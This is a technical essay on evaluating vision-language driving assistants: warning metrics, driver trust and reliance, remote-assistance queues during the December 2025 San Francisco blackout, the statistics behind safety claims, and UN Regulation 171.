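Utility is the fourth root of the product of ranking, the share of videos, precision and timing. Ranking is average precision at different times before the event, and timing is the mean lead time divided by five seconds, capped at 1. VLAlert's utility was 0.488. A program that alerted every second would have a precision of about 0.12, but would score 1 for the share of videos and, if the videos are long enough, 1 for timing. All six systems scored 0.50 to 0.53 for ranking. If the program scored 0.5, its utility would be (0.5 × 1 × 0.12 × 1)^(1/4) ≈ 0.49, about the same as VLAlert's. This is partly because of the fourth root, since halving the precision lowers the utility by only 16%.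 Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of dangerous and safe seconds that a model gets right, separates VLAlert from the program better, with scores of 0.648 and 0.5.

Some developers use another kind of model to predict hazards and a VLM only to explain the predictions. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes a newer version of BADAS that works this way. The explanation needs its own test because it can be unfaithful even when the alarm is well timed.

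### When a warning prevents the event

Suppose a model warns that a car is about to pull out, the driver brakes, and there is no crash. The log shows a warning without a crash, just as it would for a false alarm. If a system gives 1,000 warnings, and 100 of them are about hazards that would have caused a crash without the warning, its true precision is 10%. The log would show that figure if every driver ignored the warnings. But if drivers react in time to 95 of the 100, only five crashes follow, and the precision appears to be 0.5%.

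This can also damage the next version of the model, because a developer who trains on the log with crashes as the only events will teach the model to stay silent in situations where its warnings worked. Calibration becomes ambiguous too. At the same moment, a model could correctly predict a 70% chance of a collision if the car keeps its speed and a 5% chance given that the driver will probably brake. Logged outcomes can confirm only the second prediction, although the first is more useful to the driver.

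One answer is replay, in which the evaluator runs the model on recordings from cars without the warning system, so the warnings can't change what happened. All the tests on real dashcam video described above work this way. But a driver in a recording may have noticed the hazard and slowed down, and then a correct warning looks false unless someone labels the clip as a near miss. Replay also can't show whether a driver would have reacted to the warning.

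Wang and colleagues use the driver's reaction as the event to be predicted. They tested VLAlert on 221 clips in which a driver took control from an assistance system for safety reasons. It alerted in the five seconds before the takeover in 88.7% of them. This method counts a hazard even when the driver prevented the crash. But every clip contains a takeover, so a program that always alerts would score 100%. A driver can also take over without good reason. Two of the researchers reviewed 285 clips and removed 64 in which safety was not the main reason.

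Simulation can address the problem more directly, because an evaluator can run the same scene with and without the warning. If the car crashes only without the warning, the warning prevented the crash. Gao, Piccinini and colleagues also point out that simulators can reproduce rare situations that are often missing from real recordings. However, the result depends on the simulator builder's assumptions about how the driver reacts and how other road users behave. The evaluator also decides how often hazards occur, so a simulation can't show how many false alarms a driver would get on real roads.

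Wang and colleagues also tested VLAlert on 2,211 simulated crashes, and it alerted before 88.9% of them, 7.3 seconds ahead on average. They did not use the simulator to rerun the scenes with a driver who reacts. The test had no safe clips either, so it could not distinguish a system that recognizes danger early from one that warns constantly.

The third answer is to have experts judge whether a warning was justified, whatever happened next. This can give credit for a sensible warning about a bus even if no child was behind it. But experts may disagree about when a danger becomes apparent. Zhao and colleagues show four example clips and consider the marked start of the danger too early in two and too late in one. Datasets also define this start differently. According to Goldshmidt and colleagues, one marks it when another vehicle appears, and another when the accident seems inevitable. Many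 datasets label only the whole video and give no times, as *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes.

Experts also have to decide whether to count hazards that don't threaten the car with the camera. Goldshmidt and colleagues reviewed the crashes in DAD, an older dashcam dataset, and 150 of the 163 they kept did not involve that car. A model trained on such clips may warn about a collision two lanes away that the driver can safely ignore.

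Hindsight is probably the most serious weakness of expert labels. Someone who knows that a clip ends in a crash can find signs of danger that no driver would have noticed. In Liu and colleagues' dataset, the experts had already seen what happened next when they confirmed that the early sign pointed to the hazard. An evaluator can reduce this bias by ending each clip before the outcome, mixing in clips of uneventful driving, and asking several experts independently whether they would want a warning.

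## Do the answers help the people who receive them?

A correct, early warning may make no difference if the driver has already seen the cyclist or doesn't understand the message. *Operator utility* is the change in a person's decisions and outcomes from having the system, compared with not having it, minus the time and attention it takes to use. Scores for explanations, confidence and warnings can't measure this because they evaluate only the model's output.

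Suppose remote assistants handle 1,000 requests from stopped vehicles. Using video alone, they make 60 wrong decisions and take 20 seconds per request. When they also read a model's written summary, they make 50 wrong decisions and take 30 seconds per request. The summaries prevent 10 errors but add 10,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes for each error avoided. Other vehicles may be waiting for help during that time, so it is worth spending if the errors would have caused collisions but not if they would only have delayed a passenger.

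The comparison should also include a warning simpler than a language model's, such as a beep. A driver who brakes sooner after hearing "cyclist merging from the right" might have braked just as soon after a beep, in which case the words didn't speed up the response.

### What to measure

*Decision accuracy* is the share of decisions, such as whether to brake or whether to let a stopped vehicle proceed, that are right. An evaluator needs to measure it for people alone, for people with the system, and for the system alone.

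*Reaction time* is the time from a hazard or message to the person's first response, and *takeover time* is the time from a request to take over until the driver has control. Both can get shorter while the driving gets worse, as in the experiment by Huang and Pitts, so the evaluator also has to record what drivers do next, such as how hard they brake.

*Workload* is the mental effort a task takes. In a common questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, people rate things such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Eye tracking can also measure how long a message draws the driver's eyes from the road. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 metres during a two-second glance at a screen.

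*Appropriate reliance* means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Suppose an operator makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with the help of a model that is right 80 times.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 76 | 4 |
| Wrong advice | 14 | 6 |

The operator accepted 95% of the right advice but rejected only 30% of the wrong advice. With two options, rejecting wrong advice leads to the right decision, so the operator was right 76 + 6 = 82 times out of 100. That is better than the model's 80, but if the same operator would have been right 85 times alone, the advice made the operator less accurate. The overall acceptance rate of 90% is not enough to tell whether the advice helped.

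A navigation study shows how to run such a comparison. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026), people searched for treasure on 24 computer maps but could see only a small area at a time. Fifty people searched without help, and 150 others received written explanations that ranged from bad to good. People with explanations took about eight fewer steps on average, and each higher level of quality saved almost four more steps.

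Another 50 people, who could see the whole map, rated how helpful the explanations were. They rated the better explanations higher on every kind of map, but the number of steps those explanations saved varied a lot between maps. Ratings therefore could not replace measuring the steps saved, even though the two mostly agreed. The study's design is useful, but its results are not evidence about driving assistants, because people wrote the explanations and nobody was driving or short of time.

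Zhou and colleagues chose the explanations by having a language model turn each one into a plan, which a simulated searcher followed. Explanations scored higher if the searcher reached the treasure, and lower if the path was long or the explanation had to be interpreted again. Developers of driving assistants could screen messages in a similar way before testing them on people, although a simulated driver would not be distracted or annoyed.

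### Trust can rise without better decisions

Many studies measure how much people say they trust a system instead of whether it helps them. But more trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the system less than they should have. In the table above, an operator who trusted the model completely would have accepted all 100 pieces of advice and been right 80 times instead of 82.

Kim and Park (2025), in *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance*, compared an assistant that combined GPT-4 with image-based object detection to 45 people who had at least five years of driving experience. The people and the assistant each described three situations and suggested responses. The situations were an overturned truck on a motorway, a car struck by a loose wheel, and a crash in snow. Two experts then rated from 1 to 5 how similar the assistant's answers were to each person's.

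The average similarity was 4.20 for the descriptions but only 3.38 for the responses. Kim and Park attribute the difference to the assistant giving standardised advice while people drew on varied experience. Automatic text scores did not show this difference. METEOR, which counts matching words and accepts synonyms, was 0.76 for the descriptions and 0.75 for the responses. Similarity also does not measure correctness, since a response that no driver thought of could be better than all of theirs.

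The participants filled in a trust questionnaire before seeing any of the assistant's answers and again afterwards. Their average score rose from 50.70 to 59.97. The questionnaire has 19 statements rated from 1 to 5, so if the score is the sum of the ratings, the average rating rose from about 2.7 to 3.2. The study had no control group, and some statements concern familiarity and understanding, so the score might have risen after people read almost any competent text about the scenes.

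We don't know whether the assistant would have helped these drivers, because they made their suggestions before reading its answers and could not revise them afterward. They also read the answers without time pressure. Its advice about the overturned truck is about 80 words long and would take roughly half a minute to speak, so a driver would have reached the truck long before hearing all of it.

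A driver-coaching experiment did measure performance, and trust was a poor guide to it. In his dissertation, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, Kaufman (2025) taught 41 people to drive a racetrack in a simulator that moves with the car. All had ordinary driving experience but were new to racing. They drove, watched an automated coach drive four laps, and drove again. The lesson was mainly about the racing line, the path that lets a car take corners fastest. The control group only watched the coach, and the other three groups also received explanations.

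| Group | Change in distance from the racing line, compared with the control group | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken positions | About 0.3 m closer | Top speed rose 9 mph less than in the control group |
| Spoken positions and reasons | No significant difference | Some called the amount of information overwhelming |
| Positions drawn on the track, spoken reasons | About 0.3 m closer | No significant loss of speed |

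Two groups received the same kinds of information, but only the group that saw the positions on the track did significantly better than the control group. A person who hears "move to the left edge" still has to work out where that is. Whether the same content helps can therefore depend on how the driver receives it, and evaluating the text alone could not show this.

Trust in the coach rose after the lesson, but Kaufman found no significant difference in trust between the groups. 90% of the participants agreed that the coach was helpful, although a quarter of them had received no explanations. An evaluator could not have told from these ratings alone which lesson improved people's driving.

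The third of participants who trusted the coach most moved closer to the racing line than the third who trusted it least. They may have paid more attention, or they may have come to trust the coach because they felt themselves improving. The experiment had only 10 or 11 people in each group, so it could have missed real differences in trust. The coach followed a script based on human instructors and was not a language model. Participants learned from it before driving, which is easier than using advice while driving.

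Even on ordinary roads, the explanations people prefer can differ from the ones that help them. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) cites a driving study by Koo and colleagues in which people preferred messages that gave only the reason for the car's action, but drove more safely when the messages also described the action. Similarly, the drivers who preferred UniDrive's explanations might have driven no better with them.

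### When the explanation is wrong but the driving is right

Kaufman and colleagues tested how wrong explanations affect passengers. They made videos of an automated car in situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a tyre going flat. Each of 232 people saw nine of these situations three times, with identical driving but different explanations. When the car slowed for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In the second version the car gave the wrong reason, a cyclist, and in the third it also named the wrong action, merging right.

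After each video, participants rated the car from 0 to 10 and said whether they would rely on it or take control in that situation. The table gives the averages for the 24 situations in the final analysis.

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
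| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Confidence in the driving fell by almost half between the first and last columns, although the driving was the same. It fell further when the wrong action would have caused a crash if the car had taken it.

Whether the participants were wrong to lose confidence depends on whether the explanations are faithful. If the same software steers the car and produces the explanation, wrongly saying "a cyclist is crossing" may mean that it mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist, which gives a passenger reason to worry about its next decision. If a separate language model comments on the scene without affecting the driving, its mistakes aren't evidence about the steering. Passengers usually can't tell which system their car has. An unfaithful commentator can therefore lead them to reject a good driving system because the comments are wrong, or to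 accept a bad one because the comments are fluent and correct.

General trust in automated vehicles hardly changed in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, even though each participant watched 18 videos with wrong explanations. Participants answered trust questions before and after, and the only significant change was a fall in how well they felt they understood the cars' decisions. In Kim and Park's study, by contrast, a general trust score rose after only three competent answers.

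These results come from people with an average age of 23.6 who watched short videos online and did not have to act on their choices. The researchers wrote the explanations, and the mistakes were easy to spot because the pedestrian was on the screen. A language model's mistakes may be harder to notice, and people could then believe them. The study shows that wrong explanations are worse than accurate ones, but it can't show whether accurate ones are better than none because it had no condition without explanations.

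### Do drivers allow for the system's mistakes?

A driver can accept wrong advice and still have made a good decision, if the advice was likely enough to be right. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, propose a measure that takes this into account. They asked 315 people how good or bad various outcomes would be, such as avoiding a collision or braking for nothing. The value of a choice is then:

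value = *p* × (value if the advice is right) + (1 − *p*) × (value if the advice is wrong)

Here *p* is the system's accuracy. Decision quality is the value of the driver's choice compared with that of the best available choice.

Suppose a system advises braking because a car is about to pull out. Braking scores +10 if the car pulls out and −2 if it doesn't, while carrying on scores −10 and +1 respectively. If such advice is right only 20% of the time, braking averages 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4, and carrying on averages −0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = −1.2. The driver should brake, even though the advice is usually wrong. An evaluator who counted every accepted false warning as overreliance would mark drivers down for making the better choice. Evaluators judging whether reliance is appropriate therefore need to consider what the driver could have known and how harmful each mistake would be.

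In two simulator experiments with 54 people each, Zhang and colleagues gave drivers advice about routes, overtaking and avoiding collisions, and told them how accurate the system was. When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, their choices came close to the best available. When they had less time, they tended to make simple, cautious choices whatever the system advised, such as always avoiding a possible collision.

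In many of Liu and colleagues' scenarios, the hazard came into view too soon after the first clue for a driver to weigh the difference between 70% and 90% confidence. If the same is true on real roads, a driver has no use for a confidence figure in an emergency. The developer would have to apply the threshold rule in advance and give the driver either a plain instruction or nothing. A remote assistant helping a stopped vehicle could still use the figure.

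The measure depends on what people said they valued, so it shows whether their choices matched their preferences, not whether the choices were safe. Zhang and colleagues also tried voice alerts that became more urgent as a driver's choices moved further from the best ones. The choices improved and required some extra mental effort, but only eight people took part.

The drivers in these experiments knew the system's overall accuracy, which is different from its confidence in a particular answer. None of the participants in the studies above received a current vision-language model's confidence or abstentions, so the studies don't show what drivers would do on hearing "I can't see the crossing." They might slow down and look, as the developer intends, or they might look at the screen to find out what is wrong. An experiment could use pairs of scenes like those in DriveAnswer to measure whether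 drivers are more cautious when the evidence is missing, without slowing down needlessly when it is present.

### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Human-factors researchers distinguish *compliance* (responding when an alarm sounds) from *reliance on silence* (assuming all is well when it doesn't). False alarms mainly reduce compliance. A driver who has braked for nothing ten times will check the road before braking again, which takes longer, or will ignore the warning. In the earlier example, hazards were so rare that under 2% of warnings were true. At that rate, drivers get far more practice dismissing warnings than acting on them.

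A more sensitive model can therefore be less useful. Suppose a system detects 80 of 100 hazards and drivers act on 90% of its warnings, so 72 hazards get a response. A developer then lowers the threshold, and the system detects 95 of the hazards but gives many more false alarms. If drivers come to act on only 60% of its warnings, 57 hazards get a response. A test on recordings would show recall rising from 80% to 95% but miss this decline, because it doesn't measure how drivers react to false alarms.

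A warning can seem reasonable even when the event it anticipates does not happen. A driver who hears "bus stopped, children may cross" can see the bus and may find the warning sensible even if no child appears, while a beep at the same moment may seem like a fault. Giving a reason in words could therefore help if the reason is true and short enough, but it could also make a bad warning more persuasive.

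When a system misses hazards, the main effect is that drivers rely less on its silence as a sign that the road is clear. A driver who has seen it miss a cyclist will watch for cyclists more carefully. That makes the driver safer but removes some of the system's benefit, since the driver has to pay as much attention as before. If the system rarely misses, the driver gradually stops looking.

To tell whether warnings help drivers, an evaluator has to measure how well drivers notice the hazards that the system misses. Suppose a driver alone would notice 95 of 100 hazards. A system warns of 90 and the driver responds to every warning, which leaves 10 to notice without help. If the driver still notices 95% of those, the total is 99 or 100. If the driver relies on the system and notices only half of them, the total is 95, the same as without the system. If the driver notices fewer than half, the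 total is lower than without the system. The system's detection rate is 90% in all three cases, so that rate alone doesn't show whether the driver benefits.

A short experiment is unlikely to find this effect, because drivers need time to get used to a system and learn how often it is right. The sessions also have to include some misses. Running them in a simulator avoids putting anyone in danger.

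Silence is also ambiguous if a system speaks only when it detects a hazard, because the system may have a clear view of an empty crossing or a lorry may be blocking its view. Announcing every blocked view would resolve this, but parked vehicles block some part of most city streets, and drivers would soon ignore the announcements as they do false alarms. The system should probably announce missing evidence only when it bears on what the car is about to do.

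### What it costs to pass a question to a person

Abstention is safe only if someone else can answer. If a model abstains because it doesn't know something, such as the meaning of an unfamiliar road sign, a person may well know the answer. If it abstains because a lorry hides a crossing, a driver can lean forward or look through a side window, but a remote assistant sees the same lorry and can only tell the vehicle to wait or edge forward until the view improves. Sending the remote assistant such a question takes time and adds no evidence, so a system should record why it abstained before deciding whom to ask.

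The person a model defers to can also be wrong. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies about their remote assistants, and all seven claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The office's report cites a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo vehicle that casts doubt on this. It also found that the connection delay between vehicle and assistant varied between companies, and that each company seems to decide for itself how much delay is safe. An evaluation should count the errors of the person and the model together, because an abstention followed by bad advice is still a bad outcome.

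A car that stops to ask for help also affects other road users by getting in their way. Such stops became a serious problem in San Francisco in December 2025, but evaluating one vehicle at a time would make them seem like a minor inconvenience.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo gives its own account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog. In some cases the replies came late and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service.

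The requests came from the Waymo Driver, the company's driving system, not from a language model. But a language model that refers questions to people when it is unsure could cause the same kind of backlog.

City officials presented Waymo's data at a hearing in March. The data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). That is about one stoppage for every four or five dark signals the cars crossed, although some may have happened away from dark signals. The county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably a count of stoppages too, because *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs) puts the company's Bay Area fleet at just over half that number.

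SFCTA reports that staff had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases and that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo was also hard to reach. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

Each request may have been reasonable. A car at a dark junction has less information than usual, and on an ordinary day checking with a person causes little delay. Waymo adopted the practice as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and writes that it worked during smaller outages. The problem arose when hundreds of cars requested checks for the same reason at the same time. An abstention rate averaged over ordinary days would not have predicted this, nor would it predict what a language model does when fog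 covers a whole city.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the government should require backup remote staff for such emergencies. More staff might not have been enough. According to a post by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have to free particular cars first instead of taking requests in order.

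Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The threshold rule suggests why this is better than telling them to ask less often. If the penalty for an error is 10 and a long queue raises the penalty for abstaining from 1 to 3, the confidence threshold for proceeding without asking falls from 90% to 70%, and the car will make more mistakes. Information about the outage could justify more confidence, so that the car asks less often without taking more risk.

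### How many requests can people handle?

Waymo (2026) reported that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Their workload is not public. None of the seven companies that Markey questioned disclosed how often assistants step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The request times and rates below are therefore assumptions.

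If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants clear 140 requests a minute. If each car asks once every 20 minutes, 3,000 cars send 150 a minute, so the backlog at first grows by 10 requests a minute.

A car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests, so the queue stops growing when the cars still moving send 140 requests a minute, the number the assistants can answer. At one request per car every 20 minutes, that takes 2,800 moving cars. Of the other 200, assistants are helping 70, and 130 are waiting. At 140 answers a minute, a car waits about 56 seconds for help to start. The table repeats this calculation for other request rates, ignoring random variation.

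| Assumed driving time between requests | Requests a minute if no cars are waiting | Cars waiting | Wait for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 120 | 0 | None |
| 20 minutes | 150 | 130 | 56 seconds |
| 15 minutes | 200 | 830 | 6 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 300 | 1,530 | 11 minutes |

Going from 25 minutes to 20 would hardly be noticeable, but at 15 minutes, more than a quarter of the fleet would be standing still. So a company can go from spare capacity to blocked streets without its cars becoming much more cautious. Real queues are also less even, since a blackout stops cars in one city while those elsewhere keep driving.

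A language model's summaries could speed up this queue or slow it down. If a summary helps an assistant understand the scene sooner and cuts the time per request from 30 seconds to 20, the same 70 people can clear 210 requests a minute. If they have to check the summary against the video and take 40 seconds, they can clear only 105. An evaluator should therefore time assistants with and without the summary, and count their errors in both cases.

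The model's abstentions also add to the assistants' workload. On DriveAnswer, the untrained Gemma-4-12B declined 6.54% of the questions that it had enough evidence to answer. If 3,000 cars each sent one answerable question a minute to a model with that rate, and every abstention went to a person, the assistants would receive about 196 unnecessary requests a minute, which is more than they could handle. That figure excludes requests from questions the model was right to decline.

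## How much testing would support a claim that such a system is safe?

A claim that a model is safe must hold for questions nobody has asked it yet, while a benchmark score only describes how it did on one set of questions. Atakishiyev and colleagues repeat a warning by Salay and colleagues that it remains unclear whether a learning system's measured error rate is reliable in practice. The test may be too small, or its questions too alike, to support the safety claim. Road conditions may also differ greatly from those in the test, and the model's output may change what happens next.

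### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers in *n* test cases. Its true rate of dangerous answers, *p*, could still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the probability of a clean test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time solves this equation:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 test cases with no failures, an evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the evaluator needs about 30,000 cases with no failures.

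Whether one dangerous answer in 10,000 is good enough depends on how often the model answers. A driver who asks ten questions a day would get a dangerous answer about once every 2.7 years, but a million such drivers would together get about 1,000 a day. A warning system that decides once a second would make a dangerous decision about every 2.8 hours.

Each dangerous answer that turns up makes the claim more expensive.

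| Dangerous answers found | Cases needed to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,100 |

If a developer finds one dangerous answer and corrects the model, the count has to start again with new cases. Finding no dangerous answers in the same 30,000 cases would show little, because the developer has adjusted the model to fit them.

A good model can also fail this test. If its true rate of dangerous answers is 1 in 30,000, a third of what the claim allows, it has a 63% chance of giving at least one dangerous answer in 30,000 cases. So a developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs either a much better model or a longer test that allows for a few errors.

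This assumes that someone notices every dangerous answer. If reviewers catch only 80% of them, the limit becomes 3/(0.8*n*), and the claim requires 37,500 clean cases. If an automatic judge misses half, the claim requires 60,000.

Ordinary accuracy needs fewer cases, but small tests are still very noisy. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the true one, is:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / *n*)

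With 50 questions and 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from roughly 36% to 64%. One of the datasets that Mammen and colleagues used has 50 questions, so each question is worth 2 points. Some of the changes they report for Alpamayo 1.5 on that dataset, such as 4.44 and 9.09 points, are not multiples of 2. These figures would fit 45 and 44 questions, so some answers were probably not scored. Evaluators should always state how many answers they scored.

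A small test can make a well-calibrated model look badly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated model has a true expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, so chance can only push the measured value up. If such a model answers 50 questions, spread evenly over ten confidence groups, its measured ECE will typically be around 0.15.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) shows how to account for chance in a calibration test of a model that reads medical trials. Li simulated 5,000 test sets to find out how large an ECE a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance. On 1,218 questions, that ECE stayed below about 0.018 in 95% of the simulations. The real model's ECE was 0.017, so the test gave no sign of miscalibration. Li had also registered the criteria for success online before running the test, which prevents a researcher from choosing whichever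 measure turns out best.

### Many questions from few scenes

The formulas above assume independent cases, but driving benchmarks often include many questions about the same scene. The main test in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* has 2,830 questions from 38 scenes, or about 74 per scene. If a model mistakes a parked lorry for a moving one, it may get several questions about that scene wrong for the same reason.

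The within-scene correlation, *ρ*, measures how much more alike the results from one scene are than results from different scenes. It is 0 if sharing a scene makes no difference, and 1 if one result settles all the others. With *m* questions per scene, the number of independent questions that the test is worth is approximately:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

If *ρ* is 0.05, the denominator is about 4.7 and the 2,830 questions are equivalent to about 600 independent ones. The 0.05 is an assumption, and the table shows how the result changes with *ρ*. The last column applies the 3/*n* rule to a model that made no dangerous errors.

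| Within-scene correlation | Effective number of questions | Highest error rate after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,830 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1,630 | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 0.10 | 340 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 38 | 8% |

Writing more questions about the same scenes hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.05 between questions about the same scene, any number of questions about 38 scenes is equivalent to at most 38/0.05 = 760 independent questions. All 20,151 questions from the benchmark's 802 scenes would be equivalent to only about 9,100, and most of those scenes are meant for training.

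Clustering also makes small differences between models harder to trust. After training, Qwen got 82.86% of the pairs right and Gemma 81.20%. With 2,830 independent questions, the standard error of each figure would be about 0.7 points, but with 600 it is about 1.6, which is about as large as the gap between the two models. Because both models answered the same questions, an evaluator could estimate the gap more precisely by comparing them scene by scene.

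An evaluator can estimate the uncertainty without guessing the correlation. Li's 1,218 questions came from 333 articles, so Li resampled whole articles. For driving, the evaluator would draw 38 scenes at random from the test's 38, allowing repeats, and calculate the score on all of their questions. After doing this at least a thousand times, the evaluator would report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. The range will be wide if some scenes are much harder than others. With so few scenes, the range is only approximate, and it can't account for kinds of scene that the test leaves out.

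### Another city, camera or season

Even 30,000 independent cases support a claim only about conditions like those in the test. A confidence threshold that works for one camera may let through too many errors with another if the model is more overconfident on the second camera's images.

To check whether a threshold still works in new conditions, the evaluator should keep it fixed, run the model in those conditions, and measure coverage and selective risk again. If the threshold needs to change, the developer should choose the new one on data that isn't used in the test. Otherwise the test measures how well a threshold can be fitted to the test's own answers.

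Keeping training and test scenes separate is necessary, but it doesn't ensure that the model is tested in a new place. The nuScenes recordings come from Boston and Singapore, so a model can be trained on one street in Boston and tested on the next, with the same cameras. A harder test would train the model only on scenes from Boston and test it on scenes from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left.

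Adding bad weather to images with software is an easy way to test more conditions, but it may not reproduce how real weather affects visibility. Mammen and colleagues made fog by blending each image with a pattern of random haze. Their formula doesn't use distance, whereas real fog hides a pedestrian 80 metres away long before it hides one at 10 metres. A model's calibration on these images is useful for comparison but doesn't measure its calibration in real fog.

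An average over conditions can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a model answers 9,000 questions by day with a selective risk of 2%, and 1,000 at night with a selective risk of 15%. The overall risk is 3.3%, which matches neither the daytime nor the nighttime risk. Reporting the two risks separately also lets a company recalculate the overall figure for its own mix of day and night questions. For a fleet that gets 30% of its questions at night, it would be 5.9%.

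Each group needs enough cases of its own. In BD-HazardVLM, only 58 of the 500 photographs showed a high-severity hazard. A model that recognised all 58 could still miss up to about 5% of such hazards. That result also would not support a claim about high-severity hazards at night if only a few of the photographs were dark. A developer who can't test every combination of conditions should probably limit the claim to those with enough evidence.

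### What a recording can't show

A recording continues in the same way whatever the model outputs. Suppose the model wrongly tells a driver that the left lane is clear. In real traffic, the driver might start to move over, another car might brake, and the driver would then ask the next question while between two lanes. In the recording, the car is still in its lane when the next question comes. The test counts one error, although on the road that error could have led to several more.

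*BENCH2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested four driving models in a simulator where each output affects what the model sees next. The models output commands or plans in words, so a second, general-purpose model turned each output into steering, throttle and brake values. The driving models' success rates ranged from 2.7% to 13.0%. All four are now old, and current models may do much better.

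The second model also affected the results. Dolphins, one of the driving models, had a success rate of 10.0% with one translator and 2.7% with another, though Dolphins itself was unchanged. Each score therefore describes a pair of models. A warning system's score would similarly depend on the simulated driver used to test it, because a driver who always brakes at once would make late warnings look useful.

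Zhang and colleagues repeated their runs and give a spread of about half a percentage point for each success rate. This spread shows how much a score varies on the same set of routes. Their standard set has 220 routes, so the standard error from the choice of routes is about 2 points for a success rate of 10%, and repeating the runs can't make up for the small number of situations tested.

They also built 220 dangerous scenarios from the models' own answers. The system prompted each model to describe the scene, name what might affect it and choose an action. Another model then combined the replies into a description of a threat to simulate. This is a good way to find failures that ordinary driving would rarely reveal, but failure rates on these scenarios don't measure failure rates on the road, because the scenarios were designed to be difficult.

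An evaluator can also use simulation to compare the consequences of a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention in the same scene. But the model may respond differently to simulated images than to real ones. The evaluator can check this by recreating real recordings in the simulator and comparing the model's errors on both. If the model misses cyclists in the real recordings but not in the simulated versions, thousands of simulated hours would provide little evidence of how well it detects real cyclists.

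### What the vehicle rules require

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is the UN regulation in force that comes closest to this subject. It took effect in September 2024 and covers driver control assistance systems, which help continuously with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. An assistant that only talks about the road does not fit the regulation's definition, even if a driver brakes on its advice.

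For the systems it covers, the original text requires messages when the driver must act, when the system has failed, and when it reaches or approaches the limits of what it can handle. The messages must be "unambiguous, timely" and must not cause confusion. The system must warn of an approaching limit with "appropriate lead time", but the regulation does not specify how many seconds that is. For manoeuvres the system starts itself, it requires at least three seconds' notice where possible.

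These requirements for driver information don't mention text written by a language model or require the system to show the driver a confidence level. Some of them would still be hard for such a model to meet. For example, the manufacturer has to list and explain every message in its documentation, which is practical for fifty fixed warnings but not for a model that can write any sentence. A developer could have the model choose from a fixed list instead, which would also make testing easier.

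The regulation also counts looking at the dashboard or instrument panel as looking away. Above 10 km/h, the system must ask for the driver's attention after at most five seconds of this, so a driver who reads a long explanation there could trigger a warning to watch the road.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to state which of the system's limits it can't detect, and to justify to the approval authority why this doesn't make it unsafe. For a language model, such a limit might be a blocked view in an otherwise complete recording. Manufacturers must also take steps against overreliance, and must not mislead customers about what the system can do. A company that advertised 90% accuracy without mentioning the system's results at night might violate the last requirement.

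Some of these details may have changed, because amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposal, under review in May 2026, that would change paragraphs on system limits and on detecting inattentive drivers.

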